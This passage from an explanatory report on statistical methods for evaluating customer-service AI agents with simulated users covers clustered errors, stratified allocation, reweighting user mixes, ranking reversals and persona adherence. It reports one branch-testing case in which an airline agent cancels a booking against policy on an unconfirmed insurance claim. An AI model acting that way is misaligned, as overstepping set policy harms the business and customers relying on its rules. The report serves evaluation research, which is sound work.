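Suppose the shop's 100 hostile conversations come from 20 task-persona pairs, each run five times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same pair. The design effect is 3, so the 100 conversations give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error for hostile customers is then 7.9 points instead of 4.6, which cancels nearly all of the shop's gain from equal allocation.

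Real correlations can be higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation was 0.74. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. No amount of repetition could have narrowed the correct intervals by more than 23%, because models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems.

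The same pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for measuring how well a model does on exactly those 99 problems, because differences between problems aren't a source of error in that case. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the test's tasks and personas are the whole target or a sample from it. They are a sample for a shop that wants to know about next quarter's customers.

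Those experiments had no simulated user and used settings that kept the models' answers fairly consistent, whereas conversations vary more. In *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, one agent attempted 32 combinations of scenario and persona five times each. It always passed 15, always failed one and gave mixed results on the other 16. Repeating conversations is therefore likely to help more in agent tests than it did with programming problems, but it still can't replace adding new customers.

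How many repeats are worthwhile depends on what a new task costs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues derive the best number as

$$R^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new task}}{\text{cost of one run}}}$$

The ratio $v/\tau^2$ was about 0.28 on their problems. With that ratio, if a new task costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per task is about four. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the ratio would be 2 and the best number at the same cost would be ten.

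A language model can write a new persona in seconds, while a new customer-service task needs matching database records and a correct final state. Running an existing task with a new persona also averages out differences between people, which rerunning the old persona can't do. So it is generally better to add personas before adding repeats. The exception is when measuring pass^k, since estimating pass^4, for example, takes at least four attempts at the same task.

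### Errors when tasks and personas cross

In a crossed test, two conversations can resemble each other because they share a task or a persona. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) gives the example of two students whose exam marks may be related because they had the same teacher.

To calculate the error, take each conversation's result (1 or 0), subtract the success rate of its stratum, and multiply by its analysis weight. Call this $e_i$. Then add these numbers up within each task, within each persona and within each pair of task and persona, and square every total:

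$$\text{Var}(\hat S) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{\text{tasks}}\Big(\sum e_i\Big)^2 + \sum_{\text{personas}}\Big(\sum e_i\Big)^2 - \sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big(\sum e_i\Big)^2\right]$$

The last term is there because the first two both count conversations that share a task and a persona. Here is an invented test with sixteen conversations, all in one stratum with a weight of 1:

| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C | Persona D |
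|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track an order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange boots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return a gift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse a late refund | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent succeeds in 10 of 16 conversations, or 62.5%. At that rate, it should succeed in 2.5 of the four conversations about tracking an order. It succeeds in all four, a difference of 1.5. The differences for the other tasks are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the four squares add up to 5. The same calculation gives 5 for personas and 3.75 for task-persona pairs. The variance is therefore (5 + 5 − 3.75) / 256, for a standard error of 15.6 percentage points. Treating all 16 conversations as independent would give 12.1 points, and accounting only for tasks would give 14.0.

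*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that grouping by pair alone isn't the same thing. In this example, every pair has a single conversation, so grouping by pair makes no correction and gives 12.1 points.

The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and grouping the questions by passage tripled the error.

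Evaluators can resample the data instead of using formulas. The pigeonhole bootstrap, which *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) analyses, draws tasks and personas separately, at random with replacement, and keeps the conversations that pair a drawn task with a drawn persona. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. In a stratified test, evaluators should draw personas within each stratum to preserve the planned mix. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) resamples only personas, which treats two personas as independent even if they attempted the same scenario. The software library *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole clusters instead of single results.

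All these methods need enough clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50. With fewer, the calculated error tends to be too small. The sixteen-conversation example shows the arithmetic but is far too small to rely on. For small test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

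Comparing two agents takes far fewer conversations than measuring either one precisely, if both are tested on the same simulated users and tasks. A hard task then lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 98 retail tasks. Its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, each with a standard error of about four points. If the two tests had used unrelated tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been almost six points, too large to detect the improvement. Comparing the results task by task reduced it to 0.8 points.

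### What two large systems saved

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Neyman allocation in *ReLE* to test 304 language models on a bank of 207,843 Chinese questions. The bank has 22 strata, such as particular kinds of reasoning or professional knowledge. For each model, the system first samples 5% of every stratum to estimate that stratum's variance. It then allocates the rest of the budget by Neyman's rule with the cost adjustment, and stops sampling a stratum once the result is precise enough.

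Fang and colleagues estimate that this cut the total cost by 70%, from $69,000 to $20,700. They checked it by running 50 of the models on every question, and the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that the system keeps models in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence about the error in any one model's score. Because they compared the system with full runs, the check doesn't show how much worse a simple random sample of the same size would have been.

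The pilot also relies on a large question bank. An average stratum has more than 9,000 questions, so 5% is several hundred. In the shop's proportional test, 5% would be only about ten cooperative customers, three curt ones and one or two hostile ones, and samples that small can produce a standard deviation of zero.

She and Lin did compare their methods with random sampling. A full run of their 519-question benchmark takes about three hours, so they tried to predict the full score from fewer questions. They measured the error on 287 runs that came after the ones they used to choose the questions. The figures are the average distance from the full score, in percentage points.

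| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set, stratified by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability per run | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities per run | 1.97 | 1.03 |

The stratified method sorts the questions by estimated difficulty, cuts the list into as many equal groups as there are questions to run, and takes the middle question from each group. With 200 questions, it was slightly more accurate than a random sample of 250. The adaptive methods choose each question based on the agent's answers so far. She and Lin deployed the fixed sets even though the best adaptive method was more accurate. With a fixed set, every run uses the same questions, which makes changes easy to trace, and the system can run them all in parallel.

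Neither system tested simulated users, and the errors that She and Lin report measure only how well the score on part of a benchmark predicts the full score. If the 519 questions differ from what users ask, even a perfect estimate of the full score won't correct for that difference.

Adaptive testing also changes what a raw pass rate means. In its simplest form, the method picks the question whose outcome is hardest to predict, so a strong agent gets hard questions, a weak one gets easy questions, and both may pass about half. She and Lin therefore use the fitted model to estimate the agent's results on the questions it didn't see, and report a score for the full set.

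### Branching conversations to find failures

Some test methods are designed to find failures without preserving the real mix of users. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) presents DIVERT, which restarts conversations from the middle because full reruns repeat the same greetings and identity checks for much of their length.

It begins with several complete conversations and saves the full state, including the database, before each user turn. A language model then picks the turn where a different message would change the agent's behaviour most. Another prompt is used to generate three new messages that keep the user's goal but "challenge the agent", and the program selects the one least similar to the original. It restores the saved state, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue.

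In one example, an airline customer wants to cancel a booking but has no proof of insurance. In the original conversation, the agent follows the policy and doesn't cancel. In the branch, the customer gives an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the booking even though the airline's records show no insurance. A developer could run the original conversation many times without seeing that failure.

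Nakash and colleagues tested the method on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as both agent and user. Twelve complete conversations per task produced 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens the agent wrote, while eight complete conversations and four branches produced 16.2. The average number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81.

More than half of the gain in efficiency came from restarting midway. When the user carried on naturally from the chosen turn, the figure was 15.1, but failures appeared in only 75 tasks. Challenging messages led to failures in more tasks. The count of failures may be somewhat inflated, because a branch that starts after the agent has made an irreversible mistake will fail whatever the user writes.

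The failure rate in such a test doesn't estimate the rate among customers. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, 95% of customers give their booking number and 5% argue. The agent fails with 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its true failure rate is 12.5%. If the test has eight complete conversations and four branches, and all four branches contain arguing customers, the expected failure rate is 28%. It is higher than the true rate because the branches make up a third of the test, while only 5% of customers argue.

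Analysis weights could correct this only if the evaluator knew how often customers send each kind of reply at that point, and how likely the method was to choose it. DIVERT is designed to pick an unusual message at an especially important turn, and it does not estimate how common that message is. The branches also share their opening turns with the conversations they came from, so they are not independent evidence. An evaluator who wants both results can calculate the failure rate from the eight complete conversations, with the usual weights, and give developers the faults found in the branches to fix.

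## How far can the mix of users move an agent's score?

An overall score is a weighted average of the success rates in each stratum, so those rates are enough to calculate the score for a different mix of users without running more conversations. Khedar and colleagues publish a table of these rates. They vary the wording of the request separately from the persona. A simple request is short and direct ("Dispute this charge"), while medium and complex requests are longer and more detailed. A vague request ("something's not right with my account") leaves out the words that would identify the problem. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent achieved the user's goal, as judged by a language model.

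| Wording of the request | Tech-savvy | Budget-conscious | Error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| Medium | 68.3 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| Complex | 61.5 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Vague | 54.8 | 39.1 | 36.5 |

With equal weight on all twelve cells, the agent scores 54.9%. At one invented company, 70% of users are tech-savvy, 20% budget-conscious and 10% error-prone. Of their requests, 40% are simple, 30% medium, 20% complex and 10% vague, with the same split for every persona. Tech-savvy users with simple requests therefore make up 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, of conversations. Weighting every cell this way gives a score of 63.0%. At a second invented company, the persona shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the request shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order as before, which gives a score of 49.5%.

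The same agent therefore scores 13.5 points lower at the second company. Personas and wording contribute about equally to the drop. Changing only the persona shares lowers the score from 63.0% to 56.7%, and also changing the wording shares lowers it by another 7.2 points.

### Do the effects of persona and wording add up?

Multiplying the two sets of shares assumes that every persona is equally likely to ask vaguely. This assumption would not affect the overall score if vagueness lowered every persona's score by the same number of points, because the overall score would then depend only on the total share of each persona and each kind of wording. Khedar and colleagues say that the effects add in this way and that the gap between tech-savvy and error-prone users is "roughly constant".

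The paper's table doesn't support this. The gap between tech-savvy and error-prone users is 10.9 points for simple requests, 11.5 for medium ones, 12.6 for complex ones and 18.3 for vague ones. From simple to vague requests, scores drop by 17.3 points with tech-savvy users, 19.3 with budget-conscious users and 24.7 with error-prone users, although the paper's text puts the drop at 15 to 18 points for everyone. Scores are higher with error-prone users than with budget-conscious ones for simple, medium and complex requests, but lower for vague ones.

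Chance could explain some of this, but how much depends on the number of conversations in each cell, which the paper doesn't report. If the 49,331 conversations in the largest collection were spread evenly over eight profiles and four kinds of wording, each cell would have about 1,540. The extra 7.4 points lost when error-prone users are vague would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points. With only 100 conversations per cell, the standard error would be almost ten points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The extra loss also appears, though smaller, on the log-odds scale that the Rasch model uses, so it isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points.

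Suppose half the users are tech-savvy and half are error-prone, and half of all requests are simple and half are vague. This gives four cells, one for each pairing of user type and request type.

| Who makes the vague requests | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only error-prone users | (72.1 + 36.5) / 2 | 54.3% |
| Both groups equally often | (72.1 + 54.8 + 61.2 + 36.5) / 4 | 56.2% |
| Only tech-savvy users | (54.8 + 61.2) / 2 | 58.0% |

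All three populations have the same totals, so their scores would be equal if the effects added. People who make many mistakes are probably also more likely to struggle to name their problem, so a real population would be nearer the first row than the third. An evaluator who knows only the totals can't tell which row applies.

### A limit on how much the score can change

However odd the new mix, there is a ceiling on its effect. Write $W$ and $W'$ for two mixes. Their total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

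$$\text{TV}(W,W') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |W_h - W'_h|$$

It equals the fraction of conversations that would have to move to another stratum to turn one mix into the other. Moving a conversation changes its expected result by at most the difference between the best and worst stratum success rates. Therefore

$$|S(W) - S(W')| \le \text{TV}(W,W')\,\times\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$$

The total variation distance between the two invented companies is 0.56, and the success rates in the table span 35.6 points, so the companies' scores can differ by at most 19.9 points. The actual difference is 13.5 points. It would reach 19.9 only if every conversation that moved went from the cell with the highest success rate to the cell with the lowest.

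The bound also works before a test, when no success rates are known. The range can't exceed 100 points, so an error of 0.05 in the mix can't shift the score by more than five points. The shares of the cooperativeness levels in Meituan's Easy and Hard classes differ by only 0.10 by this measure, so that difference alone could move a success rate by no more than a tenth of the range.

With two strata, an error in the mix shifts the overall score by exactly the size of the error times the gap between the strata's scores. In one study in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, 50 simulated drivers asked a car assistant to cancel a stop on their route. Each driver came in two versions, one that volunteered travel preferences and one that gave them only when asked. The assistant satisfied the preferences of the version that volunteered them 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on which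 language model played the driver. Misjudging the share of drivers who wait to be asked by ten percentage points would therefore shift the overall rate by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

### When the better agent depends on the users

A developer who is choosing between two agents cares less about either score than about which is higher. In an invented example, agent A succeeds with 90% of cooperative users and 50% of uncooperative ones, and agent B with 84% and 65%. If $c$ is the share of cooperative users, A leads when

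$$0.90c + 0.50(1-c) > 0.84c + 0.65(1-c)$$

which simplifies to $c > 15/21$, or 71.4%. With 80% cooperative users, A wins by 82.0% to 80.2%. With 60%, B wins by 76.4% to 74.0%. A test that gives each group half the conversations and forgets the weights would pick B for both populations.

An agent's lead is more secure the further the mix of users would have to shift to erase it. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls the smallest such shift the sign-flip radius. Starting from 80% cooperative users, a shift of 8.6 percentage points erases A's lead. Huang's measure gives 0.17 for this shift because it counts both the share removed from one stratum and the share added to the other. If one agent is ahead in every stratum, the radius is infinite because no mix can reverse the order.

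That guarantee holds for weighted success rates but not for every metric. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, studied AUROC, which here measures how well a confidence score separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones. AUROC also compares answers from different groups, so the AUROC of a mixture isn't a weighted average of the groups' AUROCs. Among 595 pairs of scoring methods, they found 66 comparisons in which one method had the higher AUROC on each of the four tasks but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them.

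A benchmark may also leave out some users entirely. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out how different the missing part has to be to overturn a result. In terms of users, let $D$ be one agent's lead among the users tested and $U$ the share of the population left out. The order reverses if the lead among the missing users is lower than the measured one by more than

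$$\frac{D}{U}$$

Suppose A leads B by two points with the default user, who represents 80% of customers. For B to score higher overall, A's lead has to be more than 2 / 0.2, or ten points, lower with the other 20%, which means B has to be more than eight points better with them. The developer can judge whether that is plausible, but only testing with those customers can show whether it is true.

### Have real rankings reversed?

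*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks in τ²-bench the same but had the simulated users also suggest a wrong solution, such as cancelling an order that only needed changing. It told the users to give way if the agent objected.

| Agent | Ordinary users | Users with a misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 68.8% |
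| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6% | 53.8% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash falls from first place with ordinary users to third with misguided ones. It leads Claude by 2.2 points in the first case and trails by 12.0 in the second, so it scores higher overall only if more than 84.5% of users are ordinary. Claude's lead is much better supported than Gemini's. If each agent attempted each of the 278 tasks once and the results were independent, the standard error would be about three points for Gemini's lead and four for Claude's. Claude might therefore be the better agent for any mix of users.

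The break-even point also depends on the subject area. For airline tasks alone, it is about the same as for all three areas combined. On retail tasks, Claude leads with both kinds of user, so there is no break-even point. On telecom tasks, Gemini stays ahead until about two thirds of users are misguided. The published averages weight the three areas equally, although airline has 50 tasks and the others have 114 each. Weighting every task equally instead shrinks Claude's lead with misguided users from 12.0 to 9.7 points.

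*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case and some of the data needed to reweight its overall score. Its benchmark has 234 tasks, each with seven versions of the user's messages. One version is clear and rational. The others leave out details, add irrelevant ones, invent parameters, switch goals, contradict themselves or are hostile. All seven count equally in the overall score, so clear users make up only 14% of the test. But when a language model labelled 1,000 WildChat conversations, it put 77.4% in the clear category.

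| Share of clear users | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (the benchmark) | 37.3% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| 77.4% (WildChat) | 42.3% | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| 100% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 44.4% |

The middle row assumes that the six kinds of difficult user are equally common, because the paper doesn't give their separate shares. It does report that leaving out details is the most common problem. Claude beats GPT-5.4 by almost four points with users who do this, so its true lead in the middle row is probably larger. Even so, the reversal depends on a small difference, since Claude's advantage with clear users is 105 tasks to 103.

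### Scores move more than rankings do

Most comparisons between agents hold when the mix of users is reweighted. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) replaced τ²-bench's default user on retail tasks with six personas, including a distracted user and a sceptical negotiator. The average success rate of twelve agent configurations fell from 47% to 27%, but their ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.83).

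That figure is less reassuring than it looks. All twelve configurations used the same model, and the researchers had deliberately impaired four of them, for example by cutting off their output after a few dozen words. Those four came last with every kind of user, which alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.7 on average, even if the other eight were ordered at random.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern without broken agents:

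- *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests emotional support, reports that difficulty varies across subgroups of personas and scenarios while the ranking of systems barely moves.
- *AcuityBench* (2026) asks models how urgently a patient needs care. Leaving out one source of cases moved scores by up to 13.5 points and one model by five places. The best and worst models kept their positions when the researchers changed the mix.
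- *NFTBench* (2026) has the same top three agents under three different weightings, while the model in fourth place drops to sixth under one of them.
- *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept only the questions that treat different model families most alike. This reversed 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families. In most of the benchmarks, the excess over chance was concentrated among models that had been almost level.

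Some apparent reversals are also noise. Li compared 276 pairs of systems on two smaller versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in public software projects. Four pairs changed order in one version and two in the other, no more than in random subsets of the same size. Huang took the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified and gave every software project equal weight. Of the 45 pairs, 5 had a clear and stable winner, 1 was sensitive to the weighting, and 39 were too close to call. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

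A stable overall ranking is of limited help to a developer, who is usually choosing between agents with similar scores. In Bodhwani and colleagues' wider comparison of 25 agents, 55% of the pairs in the top half differed by less than ten points. A modest change in the mix of users could change which agent in such a pair scores higher, and these pairs also take the most conversations to tell apart.

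Reweighting can also make rankings agree better. When Sun and colleagues removed questions from difficulty ranges that a maths benchmark covered too heavily, its rankings came closer to those from a wider set of maths benchmarks. They had no particular target population, so they aimed for an even spread of difficulty. That is reasonable for measuring general ability, but the shoe shop couldn't use it to predict how its own customers will fare.

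### Four ways to summarise robustness

A weighted mean can hide a group that the agent serves badly, so evaluators often want a second number. The choice of that number can change which agent ranks best. Agent C, invented like A and B, succeeds with 62% of cooperative users and 60% of uncooperative ones.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, 80% cooperative | 82.0% | 80.2% | 61.6% |
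| Worst stratum | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| Gap between strata | 40 points | 19 points | 2 points |
| Worst case, 70% to 90% cooperative | 78.0% | 78.3% | 61.4% |

C looks best by the gap alone, although it fails more than a third of all users. Any measure of spread has this problem when used on its own. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure of how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark, and sensibly recommend reporting it beside the average.

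An agent's score in its worst stratum doesn't depend on how common each group is, which suits an evaluator who wants a minimum standard for everyone. But chance tends to make this score too low. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time in each of six strata, and the evaluator runs 20 conversations in each. The lowest of the six measured rates will average about 57%. Splitting users into more strata lowers it further, so more careful testing can make the agent look worse. Choosing the worst stratum from one set of conversations and measuring it again with new ones removes this bias.

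The last row of the table lies between the mean and the worst stratum. The evaluator picks a reference mix $W_0$ and a radius $r$, and finds the lowest score among all mixes within that distance:

$$S_{\text{worst}}(r) = \min_{W:\ \text{TV}(W,W_0)\le r}\ \sum_h W_h\,p_h$$

You can find the lowest score within a radius $r$ by hand by moving a share $r$ from the strata with the highest success rates to the one with the lowest. At $r = 0$ the result is the weighted mean, and with a large enough radius it is the success rate of the worst stratum. With a radius of 0.10, A loses 0.10 × 40, or 4 points, and B loses 0.10 × 19, or 1.9, so B moves just ahead. For the first invented company in the persona table, the same radius lowers the score from 63.0% to 59.5%.

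The radius is hard to choose. A shop could base it on how much the share of cooperative customers varied from month to month over the past year. Movahhedrad and colleagues, who use the same kind of range, insist that it be justified from outside the test, because an evaluator who sees the results first can pick a range that favours the preferred system. A radius alone also allows mixes that would never happen, such as every extra customer being both hostile and vague, so adding known limits on particular groups makes the result more realistic.

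In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use people's preferences between pairs of answers to give each model a probability of being chosen. They choose the probabilities that do best under the least favourable plausible shift in the preference data. The result can be a set of good models instead of a single winner, which fits a case like A and B better than a ranking does.

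### Repeated success with a mixed population

Computing pass^k within each stratum before averaging, as in the shoe-shop example, matters most when the strata are far apart. Suppose half the users are easy and half are difficult, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the first group and 30% with the second. Assume that all tasks within a group are equally hard. For three attempts at the same task,

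$$\text{pass}^3 = \frac{0.9^3 + 0.3^3}{2} = \frac{0.729 + 0.027}{2} = 0.378$$

Pooling the groups first gives a success rate of 0.6, and 0.6³ is 0.216. This is too low because each task keeps the same user for all three attempts, so an easy user is easy every time. The 0.216 figure is the chance that the agent succeeds with all three of three users drawn independently from the whole population.

The mix can therefore change a ranking by pass^k even when it doesn't change the ranking by average success. An agent that succeeds 65% of the time with every user has a higher average than this one, which averages 60%, but its pass^3 is only 27.5%. The uneven agent has a higher pass^3 because it almost always succeeds with one half of the users, even though the other half can hardly ever rely on it. Reporting pass^k for each stratum shows this difference (72.9% and 2.7%).

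### What a report should disclose

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of strata, with the number of conversations and successes and the population share for each joint cell. Readers can then recalculate the score with their own shares. Separate tables for personas and scenarios aren't enough, as the three scores from the same totals showed. Readers also need the result of each attempt to calculate pass^k, and they need to know which conversations share a task or a persona to estimate the error.

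A report should give the source of the population shares and the date they were measured. If they weren't measured, it should call the weights assumptions. It should also label any average over a group that was deliberately balanced or made difficult.

The model playing the user also belongs in the report, with its version, settings and instructions, because scores from different simulators aren't comparable even when the persona shares are the same. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes tests in which only that model changed. One agent's success rate on τ²-bench's retail tasks was 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. That 23.7-point difference is larger than the one between the two invented companies.

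The definition of success affects an agent's score as much as the mix of users does. Huang found that counting a τ²-bench task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. Changing the mix can also change average satisfaction without changing the success rate. In Bodhwani and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded with 38% of anxious users and 38% of sceptical users, but a language model's estimates of the two groups' satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

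If AI models helped select the scenarios, the report should name them. Li compared how models ranked on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with how they ranked on only the MMLU questions kept in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's makers had dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and then reviewed the rest. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order firmly reversed. In every pair, the model that lost ground was a descendant of two Llama 2 models, whose family had supplied half the panel. The later review may have contributed to the reversals, but a reader who didn't know about the panel would have no reason to suspect the ranking.

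A claim that one agent beats another should also include the margin of error for the difference and the user mix at which the ranking changes. Suppose the shoe shop tested A and B with 400 separate conversations per agent in each stratum. With 80% cooperative users, A leads by 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about four points, and B moves ahead if the cooperative share falls below 71.4%. Among uncooperative users, B leads by 15 points, plus or minus seven. The shop can be confident that B serves uncooperative customers better, but not that A is better overall.

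## Do simulated users behave as assigned, and how can the result be checked against people?

An evaluator labels a conversation "uncooperative" because the simulated user was instructed to be uncooperative. The language model playing the user may not follow that instruction, and every stratum's success rate so far depends on the assumption that it does.

### How simulated users leave their roles

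The best-known failure is that simulated users revert to being helpful. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o replay 600 real chatbot conversations, and a language model judged whether the simulated user resembled the original person. When GPT-4o knew only the person's goal, it matched their manner, writing style, way of sharing information and pacing in 6% to 8% of cases. Adding a detailed profile of the person's habits raised the figures to between 26% and 39%.

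Some models exaggerate the assigned personality instead. With τ-bench's original personality instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters, compared with 514 without them, and its use of frustrated language rose eightfold. GPT-4o's hardly changed. The same label can therefore produce quite different strata depending on which model plays the user.

A persona can also keep a simulated user from conveying its task clearly. In one airline scenario, the customer wanted to cancel two particular reservations. A simulated user with a terse persona asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four.

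The agent's success doesn't prove that the simulated user stayed in role. Jain and Sandhu found that the user had broken at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. In one, a user with a faulty phone said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

Simulated users can also drift from their roles during a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona partway through reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The best method reduced drift by 87%, using a second model to write a specific correction, such as telling the student to sound more distracted. That model saw the student's scores on the same symptom scale used to measure drift, which probably inflates the result. No method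 eliminated drift, but many customer-service chats are much shorter than 28 turns.

Checking the simulated user's behaviour can reduce faults. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, human annotators found no faults in 97.5% of the dialogues when the simulated user had a revision step, compared with 82.5% when it did not.

### MatrAIx's adherence test

Li, Hao and colleagues tested whether MatrAIx's personas affect behaviour. They chose ten attributes: emoji use, humour, politeness, storytelling, jargon, verbosity, formality and three coding habits. For each attribute, five personas had it and five had its opposite. Each persona completed a task in each of four settings (a survey, a chatbot, a website and an app), for 400 trials in total. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each persona had behaved as described.

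| Trials with the assigned behaviour | Claude Opus 4.8 as the user | GPT-5.6-sol as the user |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 trials | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Three coding habits | 100% | 91% |
| Seven style attributes | 88% | 73% |
| Survey | 96% | 91% |
| Chatbot | 92% | 82% |
| Website | 95% | 68% |
| App | 83% | 76% |

Some instructions failed completely, which the averages don't show. In the app, none of the five Opus personas told to drop politeness did so, and only one of five avoided storytelling. GPT-5.6-sol never produced a long-winded user in any of the four settings. The groups are small, but these failures matter for agent tests because rude and rambling customers are among those an evaluator most wants to include.

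Li, Hao and colleagues attribute the politeness failure to the model's training, which discourages rudeness. Training can't be the whole explanation, because at least four of the five blunt personas were blunt in the survey and on the website. An app may give the user fewer chances to be rude.

No human checked the 400 verdicts, and for one column of the table the same model was both actor and judge. Automatic judges sometimes miss broken rules. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tests, the language model judging the simulated user found no broken rule in 23 of the 54 conversations where the user skipped a required action on its phone.

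*AgentPersonaBench* relies less on judges. Its tasks never mention the trait under test. For example, a vegan persona might have to order dinner from a menu that doesn't label vegan dishes, and a program checks the order. The best of 20 model configurations passed 84.7% of the tasks. When the same situation appeared in all four settings, the models passed all four versions only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time.

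### Following a description and resembling a person

A simulated user could follow its persona description perfectly and still resemble no actual customer. Testing realism therefore requires comparing its behaviour with people's, as well as checking its adherence to the description. Li, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

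In another of their studies, about 1,000 personas looked at the price plans for Notion, a note-taking app. The share choosing a paid plan was 23.2% with Opus 4.8 playing them, 75.8% with GPT-5.5 and 93.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's good adherence score is no reason to think that 23.2% of real people would choose a paid plan.

Tests of realism can miss faults in simulated users, so they need checking too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on web apps, games and other products. They then introduced ten kinds of fault into the simulated users, for instance by changing their goal, removing their requirements or telling them to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. A fourth, adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison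 with people on τ-bench, detected none. Some combined scores rose when the simulated users were told to approve broken work.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of measures that detected all ten faults, although they also designed the faults. The measures cover whether simulated users rank agents correctly, whether their behaviour as a group matches people's, and whether each one keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. None of the six simulators compared on 351 real sessions was best at all three. An evaluator who wants success rates for separate strata therefore can't rely on a simulator just because it ranks agents well.

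### What mislabelled conversations do to a score

Agent A from the earlier comparison succeeds with 90% of users who act cooperatively and 50% of those who act uncooperatively. If a fraction $m$ of the users labelled uncooperative actually cooperate, the measured rate for that stratum is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,p_{\text{uncoop}} + m\,p_{\text{coop}}$$

An agent might score 90% with cooperative simulated users and 50% with uncooperative ones. If a fifth of the users assigned to be uncooperative cooperate instead, the score for that stratum becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90, or 58%, and the gap between the strata shrinks from 40 points to 32. If 20% of customers are uncooperative, the overall score rises only from 82% to 83.6%, so the error is easy to miss.

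The same mislabelling can still change a decision. Agent B's success rate is 84% with cooperative customers and 65% with uncooperative ones, but mislabelling raises the measured uncooperative rate to 68.8%. A then appears to beat B when more than 64.3% of customers are cooperative, while the true threshold is 71.4%. A shop where 68% of customers are cooperative would therefore choose A, although B would serve its customers slightly better.

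Deleting the conversations in which the user stepped out of role can introduce a new bias. Shim and colleagues' impatient users, for example, get angry only when something goes wrong, so keeping only the angry conversations would remove most of those in which the agent succeeded without trouble. As with real chat logs, it is safer to judge users by their opening messages. Another option is to fix the persona and rerun the whole stratum.

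### Two sources of error

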